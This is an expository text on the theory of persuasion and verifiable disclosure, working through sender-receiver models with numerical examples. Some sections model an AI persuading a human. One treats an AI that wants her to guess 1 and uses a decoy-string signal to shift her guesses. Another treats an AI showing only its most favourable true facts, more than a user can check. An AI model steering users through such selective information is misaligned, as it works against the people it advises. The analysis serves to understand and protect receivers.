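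If we do this for every possible prior and keep the highest line each time, we get a curve that Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. It is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the original graph. In the prosecutor's case, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 1/2, then stays at 1. The sender's best payoff is the height of this curve at the prior, and the sender gains from persuasion only if the curve is higher there than the original graph. The same result holds with more than two states, but the graph needs more dimensions.

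The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages lead the receiver to take the same action, the sender can merge them, and the receiver will still want to take that action. Each message then amounts to recommending an action that the receiver has reason to take.

In the approval example, the sender gets no approvals under cheap talk, so the ability to commit raises the approval rate by 60 percentage points. The example of the think tank with two reforms shows where such a gain comes from. The think tank gets 2 if its favourite reform passes and 1 if the other does. Under cheap talk, the lawmaker has to reject the favourite half the times it is recommended, because otherwise the think tank would recommend it in every state. A think tank that can commit uses the same signal, but the lawmaker can pass the favourite every time it is recommended. This raises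 the think tank's average payoff from 1 to 5/3.

### How much the sender chooses to reveal

The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief in guilt reaches 1/2. If a receiver instead gave out money in proportion to her belief that a proposal is good, a sender who wanted as much money as possible could not gain by choosing what to reveal. With a prior of 0.3, the receiver's belief would average 0.3 under every signal, so the sender would get the same amount on average.

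In general, how much the sender should reveal depends on the shape of the sender's payoff graph. The sender does best to reveal everything if the graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it, and to reveal nothing if the graph is concave, meaning that such lines lie below it.

Most graphs are neither concave nor convex. For these, Kamenica and Gentzkow give two conditions that together guarantee that the sender gains. First, there must be some news that the sender would want to share if it had it. Second, the receiver must strictly prefer one action at her prior, so that a small change in her belief does not change what she does. The sender can then combine a small chance of very good news with a large chance of slightly bad news. Only the good news changes the receiver's action, so the bad news does not hurt the sender. If the first condition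 fails, no signal helps the sender. The second condition holds for almost every prior when the receiver has a finite number of actions.

In one of their applications, a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The socially best policy is an unknown number ω between 0 and 1, and the politician chooses her expected value of ω. The lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α measures how closely the lobbyist's preferred policy tracks the socially best one. Apart from terms that no study can change, the lobbyist's payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation. If α is above 1/2, this is convex and the lobbyist pays for a completely revealing study. If α is below 1/2, it is concave and the lobbyist pays for no study. The choice doesn't depend on how far ω* is above 1.

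In the Crawford–Sobel model of cheap talk, where the sender cannot commit, a large bias leaves only babbling. A sender that could commit would reveal the state exactly, however large its bias, because its expected loss rises with the receiver's error. Since the lobbyist never wants a slanted study either, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest some reasons why industry-funded research so often favours the industry. The intended audience may not be fully rational, or the lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards. Real payoffs may also differ from those in the example.

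### Why the receiver ends up indifferent

Under the prosecutor's optimal investigation, the judge acquits only defendants who are certainly innocent. If the investigation cleared some guilty people, he could design it to incriminate them instead, which would add convictions and make an incriminating result more convincing. When the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could design the investigation to incriminate a few more innocent people, and she would still convict.

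Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two properties hold generally. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. When she is uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, apart from some special cases that a slight change in the sender's preferences would remove. A car dealer who follows this logic tells some customers that the car is not for them. The others become just confident enough to buy at the going price, and the dealer keeps all the benefit from the information.

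So a sender's candour is a poor guide to whether he shares the receiver's interests. The prosecutor is always right when he clears someone, but half of the people he incriminates are innocent. A judge who checked only the people he cleared would find no errors. To judge his reliability, she has to check the incriminating results, because those are the ones he wants her to act on.

The judge's indifference also means that even weak evidence of her own would help her. Suppose she has a second test that is right 60 percent of the time for both guilty and innocent defendants, and she applies it to everyone the prosecutor incriminates. If the prosecutor has not anticipated this, her share of correct verdicts rises from 70 to 76 percent. A prosecutor who expects the second test will redesign his investigation to account for it, using a new payoff graph that averages over its possible results.

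### An AI that always wants the same answer

In the model of Yachbes and Tardos, an AI wants a human to guess 1 for as many bits as possible. With a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, the model matches the approval example, and the human guesses correctly 70 percent of the time. With several independent bits, the human gains nothing from the AI, because it can treat each bit as the prosecutor treats a defendant.

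Their ceiling for correlated bits rests on a simple trade-off. For a single bit, add 1 if her guess is correct and another 1 if her guess is 1. The total is never more than 1 plus the true value of the bit. Let R be the expected number of correct guesses among n bits, S the expected number of bits she guesses to be 1, and P the expected number that really are 1. Then

R + S ≤ n + P

In the approval example, the right-hand side is 1.3. Perfect information reaches it with R = 1 and S = 0.3, and the AI's best signal reaches it with R = 0.7 and S = 0.6. Between these two, each extra percentage point of approvals lowers the receiver's accuracy by one percentage point.

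An upper limit on R therefore follows from a lower limit on how well the AI can do for itself. To find that lower limit, Yachbes and Tardos describe a signal the AI can always use. The AI draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the human both the decoy and the true string, without telling her which is which. Each is equally likely to be the true one, so wherever at least one of them has a 1, she is willing to guess 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, she then guesses 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

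This can be compared with two other numbers. If the AI told the truth, she would guess 1 with probability p. The most that any signal can achieve for that bit is 2p, or 1 if 2p is larger than 1, for the same reason that the prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. The decoy signal always gets the AI at least halfway from the first number to the second. Call the sum of these maximum values M, so that S is at least (M + P)/2 under the AI's best signal. The human's prior-only payoff, R₀, equals n + P − M. Putting these together gives

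R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = (n + R₀)/2

The human can always get at least half of the bits right from her prior alone, so R₀ is at least n/2, and R is at most 3/2 times R₀.

In the six-bit example, only six of the 64 possible strings can occur, so the bits are correlated. If the AI could treat each bit separately, the human would guess 5.8 bits to be 1 on average. But a message about one bit also reveals information about the others, and the best the AI can achieve is 5. For instance, after one of its messages, she knows that the string is either 100101 or 100110. She guesses 1 for both of the uncertain last bits, as the AI wants, but she also learns the first four bits for certain, including two zeros. The AI's average is 0.8 lower than if it could treat the bits separately, and her expected number of correct guesses rises by exactly that amount, from 3.1 with her prior alone to 3.9.

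Weak correlation helps her only a little. If every string has at least 95 percent of the probability it would have if the bits were independent, her payoff is at most 10 percent above R₀. The exact ceiling for the general case is unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2. Both figures are optimistic, because Yachbes and Tardos assume that when several signals are equally good for the AI, it uses the one that is best for her.

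### What the sender must know about the receiver

To design his investigation, the prosecutor has to know the judge's prior and the probability of guilt at which she convicts. If that threshold, t, is above 0.3, he can get convictions in a share 0.3/t of all cases, which is 50 percent when t is 0.6. But if her threshold is 0.6 and he designs the investigation believing it is 0.5, she never convicts.

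A prosecutor who does not know how sure of guilt the judge must be to convict can protect himself by offering stronger evidence. Suppose that half of all judges require a probability of guilt of at least 0.5 and the other half require at least 0.75. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues point out in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) that the problem reduces to the standard one if the sender can assign probabilities to the receiver's possible preferences. The graph now shows the probability that the judge convicts at each belief: 0 below 0.5, one half from 0.5 to just under 0.75, and 1 from 0.75 up. Aiming for a belief of 0.75 gets the prosecutor convictions in 40 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent if he aims for 0.5. He therefore runs the stricter investigation, which incriminates all the guilty defendants and one in seven of the innocent.

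The lenient judge now makes the right decision 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if the sender had known her threshold. This gain disappears if fewer than one in three judges are strict, because the sender then does better to give up on persuading them and aim for the lenient threshold of 0.5.

A sender that personalises its persuasion by learning a rational receiver's threshold can eliminate everything she was gaining from its messages, but it cannot leave her worse off than if she had acted on her prior alone. Pan and colleagues study a sender that learns how strongly the receiver responds to evidence. They prove that even a receiver who responds too weakly does no worse, on average, than she would with no message.

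A receiver's own information protects her only if it is accurate enough. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) consider a government that wants a firm to invest. Investment earns the firm 0.55 in a good state and loses it 1 in a bad state, and the two states are equally likely. If the firm has no further information, the government can get it to invest always in the good state and 55 percent of the time in the bad one. The result can change if the firm has information that is right with probability q, which the government also sees. At q = 0.6 nothing changes, because the firm would stay out whatever its information indicated. At q = 0.7 good news alone would make the firm invest, and by their equations the government can get it to invest in the bad state only about 47 percent of the time. At q = 0.9 the figure is about 16 percent.

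A sender may not know enough about the receiver to put probabilities on her preferences. Babichenko and colleagues look for the signal with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the approval rate the sender achieves and the rate it could have achieved had it known her preferences. When there are many states and the sender knows nothing about her preferences, no signal gives a useful guarantee. But if the sender knows how she ranks the states, for example that she prefers a better product to a worse one, it can keep its regret to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. This often requires an unlimited number of graded messages, whereas a sender who knows her preferences needs only two. The guarantee is not strong, since a sender whose best possible approval rate is 30 percent could still get no approval at all.

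Very small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences usually does the sender little harm. If the judge's threshold might be anywhere up to 0.51, the prosecutor can design the evidence to reach 0.51 and still get convictions in 59 percent of cases. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that this is typical when the numbers of states and actions are finite. In an exception they describe, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and a long-term contract is worth 1 to her and a short-term contract 0.1. A recruiter who is sure that she is qualified values the two contracts equally. If he breaks the tie in her favour, she can reveal everything and expect 0.5. If he even slightly prefers the short-term contract, no evidence will get her the long-term one, and her expected payoff is below 0.1.

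Gradwohl and colleagues show that the sender's payoff is sensitive to such tiny differences exactly when it depends on how the receiver breaks ties. The payoff does not depend on tie-breaking in the approval example, because the sender can make its evidence slightly stronger than necessary and lose almost nothing. Persuasion with commitment is therefore much more robust than cheap-talk equilibria that require the sender to be exactly indifferent.

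### Several receivers

If each receiver cares only about her own action, and the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, adding receivers changes nothing. A chatbot that advises a million people on separate purchases plays the same game a million times, and each person keeps her guarantee. New effects appear when a receiver's payoff also depends on what other receivers do.

Economists call this wider problem information design. Bergemann and Morris describe a designer who commits to a rule for sending each player a recommendation. The rule must satisfy a condition they call obedience, which means that no player can do better by ignoring a recommendation, given what it reveals about the state and the other players' actions. The designer can achieve any outcome that meets this condition. Because the condition is a set of linear inequalities, a computer can find the best outcome by standard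 methods.

The designer must also decide whether to speak publicly or privately. In the investment example, suppose two uninformed firms each earn an extra 0.05 if both invest. The government then does best by publicly giving both firms the same recommendation, and in the bad state they invest together 63 percent of the time. If each firm instead loses 0.05 when both invest, the government does better with private recommendations. In the bad state, it tells one firm, chosen at random, to invest and the other to stay out. A firm told to invest doesn't know whether the state is bad or whether its rival is also investing.

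More information can also make everyone in a group worse off. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara 2016) gives an example in which three voters decide by majority whether to adopt a proposal. There are three equally likely states, and every voter gets 0 if the status quo stays. If the proposal passes, the payoffs are as follows.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
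| Voter B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Without information, each voter expects to lose 0.3 from the proposal, so all three vote against it. If they knew the state, the two losers would outvote the winner. But a politician who wants the proposal to pass can commission a study that rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. If the study rules out state c, voters A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. They each expect to gain 0.05, so they outvote C. Each of the other two results gives a different pair the same reason to vote yes. The proposal therefore always passes, and before seeing the result each voter expects to lose 0.3, even though the study is accurate and everyone interprets it correctly.

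This is consistent with the guarantee for a single receiver, which takes everyone else's behaviour as given. If voter A ignored the study and always voted no, the proposal would still pass whenever the study ruled out state a, and she would lose 1 each time. Her expected loss would be 0.33 instead of 0.3, so she is better off reading the study. Each voter loses because the others read it too, and they would all be better off if nobody could.

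Alonso and Câmara prove that when a majority would reject a proposal without further information, the study that best serves the politician never makes a majority of voters better off under majority rule. It can hurt a majority even when all the voters would agree if they knew the truth. This can happen when voters differ only over how bad the various bad outcomes are, because the politician can then persuade different majorities with different results. Requiring unanimity prevents this harm, because the politician has to convince every voter with the same result.

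The evidence in these voting examples is public, but private messages give the sender more power. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes an election with seven voters in which the sender can always get their candidate elected with private messages but never with public ones.

*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann 2019) obtains a much more extreme result for large electorates. Each voter has some private information, and without a sender the majority almost always chooses as it would if it knew the truth. Public messages cannot change this, but with private messages the sender can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, including the wrong choice in every state. To do this, the sender usually tells every voter the truth, but occasionally sends nearly everyone an empty message and a few voters the opposite of the truth.

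A voter in this model reasons that her vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If they had all received true messages, the result would probably not be close. So if her vote matters, the messages are probably misleading, and she votes against what hers suggests. Most of the others do the same, even when the messages are true. In one numerical example, a sender who always prefers the same option gets it chosen 93 percent of the time by a group of only 11 voters. In another, manipulation almost always succeeds among 199 voters even though 40 percent of them take their messages at face value. If all of them did, the majority would nearly always choose correctly, because the messages are nearly always true.

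## Theory: when claims can be proved but bad news can be withheld

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example must report everything he finds, but most people who hold evidence can withhold some of it. A firm sees its test results before it decides which to publish, and a job applicant need not mention a poor grade. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender may stay silent or be vague, but its claims are true, because the receiver can check them or the law punishes lies.

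### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose a product is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to buyers, with equal probability. The seller knows which, can prove it at no cost, and wants the highest price. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If no seller disclosed anything, every product would sell for 2.5, so a seller whose product is worth 4 would prove it. Silent sellers would then have products worth 1, 2 or 3, and their price would fall to 2. A seller whose product is worth 3 would also gain from proving it, which would lower the price of a silent seller's product to 1.5, so a seller whose product is worth 2 would prove it too. Only a seller whose product is worth 1 has no reason to disclose, so buyers infer that a silent seller's product is worth 1.

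Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. Xu Jiang shows in the lecture notes *Module 4* that if quality can be anything between 0 and 1, the price when quality is not disclosed falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then to 1/8, and so on towards zero.

The chain of steps suggests where the process ends, and a short proof confirms that it can end nowhere else. Let P be the price of a silent seller's product. Every seller with quality x above P discloses, so silent sellers have quality of at most P, and buyers pay the average quality of that group:

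P = E[x | x ≤ P]

Numbers that are all at most P can average P only if they all equal P. This happens only when P is the lowest possible quality.

The proof in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) also covers vague claims, such as a salesman's statement that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard. Because the salesman could always prove exactly what he knows, his report in equilibrium must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the one she would form from all his data. But Bayes' rule makes the two estimates equal on average. Since the first is never below the second, they must be equal in every case, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters to her.

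Babbling is always an equilibrium in cheap talk, but it is not one when claims can be proved. Milgrom rules it out because a buyer who ignored the proof she was shown would be acting against her own interest.

In the approval example, a sender with a good proposal proves that it is good and wins approval, while a sender with a bad one can only stay silent or be vague, and the receiver rejects it. She approves 30 percent of proposals, and every decision is correct. She was right only 70 percent of the time both under cheap talk, when she approved none, and under the prosecutor's investigation, when she approved 60 percent.

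### The suspicion that unraveling requires

In Milgrom's model, the buyer interprets every report in the way least favorable to the product. If the salesman says that his product meets or exceeds a standard, she concludes that it only just meets the standard, because a salesman who could prove something better would have done so. She can reason this way without thinking him dishonest.

This reasoning can take many rounds, which Heifetz, Meier and Schipper trace in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (2021). First the buyer works out how to respond to proof of the highest quality, then the seller with the best product works out that it should offer that proof, and each further step down the scale takes two more rounds. With four levels of quality, the buyer needs seven rounds to be sure that a completely vague seller has the worst product. Real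 buyers may stop earlier. Farina and Leccese note in *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025) that receivers in experiments often remain too optimistic about what a sender has left out.

This optimism does more harm to a receiver who approves unless she hears bad news than to one who rejects unless she hears good news. In the approval example, a receiver who treats silence as no news still believes that the proposal is good with probability 0.3, so she still rejects it. If 60 percent of proposals were good, the same receiver would approve every silent sender's proposal and be right only 60 percent of the time, whereas a suspicious receiver would always be right.

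Yes-or-no decisions can also prevent unraveling, even when the receiver reasons perfectly. Unraveling requires that a sender with better evidence gains by separating itself from the others, but a sender that would be approved anyway gains nothing by doing so. Suppose the sender has only partial evidence about whether its proposal is good. The evidence puts the probability that it is good at 0.9 in 20 percent of cases, at 0.3 in 40 percent, and at 0 in the remaining 40 percent. If every sender proved its exact figure, the receiver would approve only the first group and would be right 86 percent of the time.

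But in another equilibrium, senders in the first two groups prove only that the probability is at least 0.3. The probability averages exactly 0.5 across those groups, so she approves them all. She now approves 60 percent of proposals and is right 70 percent of the time. This matches the prosecutor's best result, but the sender has reached it without lying or committing to anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) cites work by Titova and Zhang on when a sender can do as well without commitment in disclosure games with finitely many actions.

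### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unraveling also assumes that the receiver knows the sender has evidence. In 1985 Ronald Dye studied what happens when she is unsure. A sender without evidence has to stay silent and cannot prove that it has none, so a sender with bad news can stay silent and pass for one without evidence.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the seller has evidence of it with probability 1/2. Sellers with evidence disclose if their quality is above some threshold y. The silent sellers are then a mixture. Half of all sellers have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share of y/2 have evidence but hide it, and their average quality is y/2. A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the price of silence must equal y:

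y = (1/2 × 1/2 + y/2 × y/2) / (1/2 + y/2)

This simplifies to y² + 2y − 1 = 0, which gives y = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Sellers with evidence of a quality below 0.414 hide it, and buyers pay 0.414 for any product whose seller is silent.

On average, buyers pay silent sellers what their products are worth. A seller that hides a quality of 0.1 gets 0.414, about four times what its product is worth, but sellers without evidence get the same price for products worth 0.5 on average. The losses of the sellers without evidence offset the gains of those who hide bad news. Buyers are also as suspicious of silence as they could reasonably be, because no other disclosure rule would make the silent sellers' products worth less on average (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*).

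More generally, if p is the probability that the seller has no evidence, the threshold in this example is √p / (1 + √p). Because of the square root, sellers can withhold a good deal of bad news even when p is small. The threshold is 0.24 when one seller in ten lacks evidence, and still 0.09 when one in a hundred does.

In the approval example, the same doubt harms the receiver in a different way. If senders have evidence half the time, those who can prove their proposal is good do so, and she rejects everything else. She approves 15 percent of proposals and makes the right decision on 85 percent of all proposals. Her only mistakes are rejecting good proposals whose senders couldn't prove their case. If 80 percent of proposals were good, a silent sender's proposal would still have a two-thirds chance of being good, so she would approve it. She would then approve every bad proposal, and the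 evidence wouldn't help her.

### When proof is costly

Proving a claim may require an audit or reveal something useful to a competitor. If disclosure costs c, a seller discloses only when its quality minus c exceeds the price it would get by staying silent. With quality again uniform between 0 and 1, and every seller informed, the threshold T satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent and get a price of 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no seller discloses.

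A moderate disclosure cost reduces the buyer's information less than doubt about whether the seller has evidence does, since only the worst sellers stay silent. It hurts sellers more because, as Smith points out, disclosure cannot raise the average price, so on average they gain nothing from the money they spend on it. At a cost of 0.1, they spend an average of 0.08 each. A seller that did not yet know its quality would therefore prefer to commit never to disclose, although it would regret this if its product turned out to be very good. In the approval example, a cost below 1, the value of an approval to the sender, changes nothing.

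### When the receiver does not know what is missing

A buyer who has never thought of safety ratings cannot be suspicious when one is missing. Heifetz and colleagues distinguish this unawareness from ordinary uncertainty, in which a buyer has a probability for each possible rating.

In their example, a product has two features, and the buyer is aware of only one. The product could be an investment fund that is managed well or badly and that may also borrow money to enlarge its bets. Borrowing makes a well-managed fund more attractive and a badly managed one less so. An investor who understood both features would therefore put the most money into a well-managed fund that borrows, followed by a well-managed one that does not, a badly managed one that does not, and finally a badly managed one that does. If the investor is aware of both features and the funds can prove each of them, attempts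 to withhold bad news unravel as before.

Now suppose she has never heard of funds that borrow, and so evaluates every fund as if it had no debts. A well-managed fund that borrows will explain borrowing to her and prove that it borrows. A badly managed fund that borrows won't raise the subject. She still works out that its management is bad, because she knows to ask about that. But she invests too much in it, because she evaluates it as a badly managed fund without debts.

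More careful reasoning would not help her, because she can assume the worst only among the possibilities she can imagine, and she has already done that. The guarantee that listening can't lower her expected payoff doesn't cover this case either, because it relies on her prior, which leaves out the possibility that hurts her.

A sender does not always benefit from the receiver's ignorance. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who designs contracts for an agent without knowing his costs, and who has not thought of some of the costs he might have. Agents with those costs would reject any contract she offered while unaware of them, so they lose nothing by making her aware of the full range of possible costs, and in the model they all do.

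Aware consumers may also protect an unaware one. In a model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, a firm sells to both groups, and its price falls or stays the same as the share of aware consumers grows, so their presence benefits all consumers. Laws that require disclosure also make unaware consumers better off, as long as the set of firms in the market stays the same. The protection from aware consumers depends on both groups paying the same price, and a seller that could tell them apart would have less reason to charge them the same.

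### When the parties bargain afterwards

Ali and colleagues study games in which the receiver responds to the sender's evidence by making an offer. For example, the sender may be a shopper who can prove to a shop how much she would pay for a product. If she discloses the exact amount, the shop can charge her that price, and she gains nothing from the purchase.

Suppose a shopper's value for the product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the product costs the shop nothing. Without disclosure, the shop charges 1/2, and she gains 0.125 on average. In one equilibrium with disclosure, shoppers with values below 1/2 prove only that their value is below 1/2. The shop charges them 1/4 and still charges everyone else 1/2. The average gain rises to about 0.156, and the shop's revenue rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. No shopper wants to prove more, because the shop would respond to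 an exact figure by charging that amount.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, and in it the shopper gains nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that, under conditions that this example meets, equilibrium payoffs in the disclosure game can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that a sender with commitment could bring about. Being able to prove claims can therefore help or hurt the sender, depending on which equilibrium occurs. They apply the result to genetic tests and insurance. A customer who is allowed to show her results to the insurer could do as well as if she had designed the information herself, or worse than if the law had forbidden her to show them.

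### When the receiver already knows something

Senders sometimes withhold good news too. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) consider a sender that can prove only that its quality is above some standard. Quality is again uniform between 0 and 1. The receiver has a private impression of the sender, which is favourable with a probability equal to the sender's quality.

Suppose the standard is 0.4 and nobody discloses. If a sender unexpectedly discloses and the receiver assumes the worst, she estimates its quality at 0.4. A silent sender of quality q can expect her to estimate 1/3 + q/3, which is 0.47 for a sender that just meets the standard and 0.63 for one of quality 0.9. Both do better by staying silent. Better senders gain more from silence because they can rely on her private impression, so it is reasonable for her to suspect low quality when a sender discloses. There is also an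 equilibrium in which every sender that meets the standard discloses, and it is the only one if the standard is above 0.5. Demanding standards therefore lead to more disclosure than lenient ones.

### Searching in secret

In all these models, chance determines what the sender knows. In practice, an adviser or a company usually decides what to investigate, and can often do so unobserved. Unraveling may then be worth less to the receiver, because it reveals at most what the sender knows, and the sender may have taken care to find out only what helps it.

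*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies a sender that can secretly investigate as much as it likes, at no cost. The claims it can prove depend on what it believes after investigating. In the approval example, suppose an auditor will certify that, given everything the sender has found, a proposal has at least probability t of being good. The sender can also stay silent.

The receiver should assume that a certified proposal is good with probability exactly t, the minimum the certificate requires. Suppose she instead expected a probability of 0.7 when the certificate required only 0.5. The sender could then investigate less thoroughly, so that a favourable result justified a belief of only 0.5, and get the same certificate more often without her noticing. Only an investigation that produces beliefs of exactly t or exactly 0 leaves the sender no way to do this, which gives the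 following results.

| What the certificate proves about the probability that the proposal is good | Approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.4 | 0% | 70% |
| At least 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| At least 0.8 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| Exactly 1 | 30% | 100% |

The weakest certificate is useless to the sender, because a belief of 0.4 doesn't win approval. The certificate at 0.5 gives the sender everything the prosecutor could get by publicly committing to an investigation. If the auditor offered certificates at every level, the sender would again choose the one at 0.5. Escudé proves that the receiver does best when only conclusive good news is provable and the sender can say whatever it likes about anything weaker. The sender then gains by finding out the truth. A receiver who can influence the rules of evidence should therefore refuse to give credit for partial proof, rather than try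 to make as many claims as possible checkable.

The auditor in this example sees everything the sender has found, but often the receiver can check a favourable result without being able to tell whether the sender threw away unfavourable ones. The test from the beginning passes 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. Suppose the sender can repeat it in secret, with independent errors each time, and show the receiver a single pass. If she knows the sender ran the test only once, a pass raises her belief to 0.66. If she knows the sender could have run it twice, her belief rises only to 0.54. With three possible tries it rises to 0.47, and she rejects. If the sender has ten tries and she thinks it had one, 89 percent of bad proposals come with a genuine pass. She then approves nearly everything, and her decisions are right less than 38 percent of the time.

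A sender can manipulate even a single test if they design it. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) models a sender who designs a test of quality that may produce no evidence, and who can pretend that it produced none. If the test is unreliable enough, the sender chooses a pass/fail test. As the test becomes more reliable, the pass mark steadily rises or falls, depending on whether the receiver can see which test the sender chose.

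The sender may also have to show its results in order but be free to choose where to stop. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds that the sender reveals results at least up to the last point where good ones outnumber bad ones by the most. It may continue past that point, even though the extra results seem unhelpful to its case.

### When some proofs are forgeries

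Evidence that a sender can sometimes fake falls between proof and cheap talk. Suppose a sender with a good proposal can always prove it, and one with a bad proposal can produce a convincing forgery with probability f. The calculation is the same as for a cheap-talk sender that is a promoter with probability f and an honest adviser otherwise. When f is 0.2, an apparent proof raises the receiver's belief that the proposal is good to 0.68. She approves 44 percent of proposals and is right 86 percent of the time. Better forgeries help the sender until f reaches 3/7, when she approves 60 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, the same result as with the prosecutor's investigation. If f rises further and she knows it, apparent proof no longer persuades her and she approves nothing.

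### More true statements than anyone can read

Some conditions for unraveling are easier to meet when the sender is a capable AI system. A user who knows that the system can search widely has less reason to believe that it found nothing, so she can infer more from its silence on a question she has asked. The system can also write out the evidence with almost no effort. The difficulty is that the user needs time to read and check it, and a system could produce far more than the roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues counted.

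Milgrom's main result in 1981 assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a salesman who has N facts about his product and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman shows her the k most favourable facts, and she infers that each of the others is no better than the worst one she has seen. She learns less than she would from all N facts, though she is not deceived.

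How much less depends on how many facts the sender had to choose from. Suppose each fact about a proposal is independently favourable with probability 0.7 if the proposal is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The receiver has time for five facts and knows how many the sender has.

| Facts the sender holds | Good proposals with at least five favourable facts | Bad proposals with at least five | Her belief after seeing five favourable facts | Correct decisions |
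|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1% | 0.88 | 80% |
| 10 | 95% | 37% | 0.53 | 73% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.31 | 70% |

With five facts in total, she sees them all and approves if at least four are favourable. With 20, almost any proposal has five favourable ones, so she learns almost nothing from seeing five and rejects every proposal. If she could read all 20, she would be right 93 percent of the time.

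A receiver who doesn't know how many facts the sender holds is more easily misled. If she thinks there are five when there are 20, she will be 88 percent sure that a proposal is good when she sees five favourable facts. But the sender can show five favourable facts for 95 percent of bad proposals, so she is right at most 34 percent of the time. Fact-checking would not protect her, because every statement she reads is true. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose number of facts the buyer cannot verify, but he left open this case, which best describes a conversation with an AI system.

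The receiver can recover much of the loss if she, rather than the sender, chooses which facts to see. If she picks five of the 20 facts at random and the sender must show them to her, they are as informative as if no other facts existed, and she is again right 80 percent of the time. To do this, she needs a complete list of the facts, including kinds she would not have thought to ask about.

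## Theory: how much the sender's power depends on commitment

In the approval example, a sender that can only talk never wins approval, while one that publicly commits to a test wins it 60 percent of the time. Many real senders can commit only partly, and their power depends on which part of the commitment is missing. A company may commission an honest study and then pressure the people who write it up, or it may keep its methods secret but publish how often its products pass.

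### A report that the sender may tamper with

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender that announces a test but may get the chance to override it. With probability x, the receiver sees the result of the announced test. With probability 1 − x, the sender learns the state and sends any message it likes. The receiver sees the message but not whether it came from the test or the sender. The model is Bayesian persuasion when x is 1 and cheap talk when x is 0.

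In the approval example, a sender that gets the chance to tamper always reports a pass. Suppose the announced test passes every good proposal and a share b of bad ones. A bad proposal then arrives with a pass with probability xb + (1 − x). As in the prosecutor's case, the receiver approves after a pass only if at most 3/7 of bad proposals get one. The sender therefore chooses b so that

xb + (1 − x) = 3/7, which gives b = 1 − 4/(7x)

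| Probability x that the report is untampered | Share of bad proposals the announced test passes | Approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 60% | 70% |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | any | 0% | 70% |

The sender makes up for its tampering by announcing a stricter test. At x = 4/7, the announced test is already perfect, so the sender cannot make it stricter. At x = 0.5, a pass from a perfect test raises the receiver's belief to only 0.46, so she rejects everything.

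The same threshold of 4/7 appeared in the cheap-talk case where the receiver did not know whether she faced an honest adviser or a promoter. Above the threshold in that case, the receiver gains as the share of honest advisers rises, because they stay honest. Here, the sender instead adds false passes to the announced test until the receiver gains nothing.

So the sender has no reason to make its reports more tamper-proof than 4/7, but it loses everything if they fall slightly short of that. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such a sudden collapse occurs for some prior and some x whenever a fully informed receiver would not choose the sender's favourite action in at least one state. They also extend the model to tampering that is more likely in some states than in others. In the approval example, tampering matters only when the proposal is bad, because good ones pass anyway.

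A collapse almost never occurs at x = 1, so the results for full commitment usually survive a small chance of tampering. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, describe an exception that depends on how the receiver breaks ties. A judge regards life imprisonment and the death penalty as equally fitting for murder, but the prosecutor would rather see an acquittal than an execution. If 25 percent of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can win convictions half the time when the judge always sentences convicted defendants to prison, but he does best to investigate nothing when she always sentences them to death.

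All these results assume that the receiver knows x. Suppose she believes nobody tampers, but the sender announces the prosecutor's test and overrides it 10 percent of the time. Nearly half of all bad proposals now get a pass, and she approves them. She is right 66 percent of the time, less often than if she had ignored the sender.

### Why weaker commitment can help the receiver

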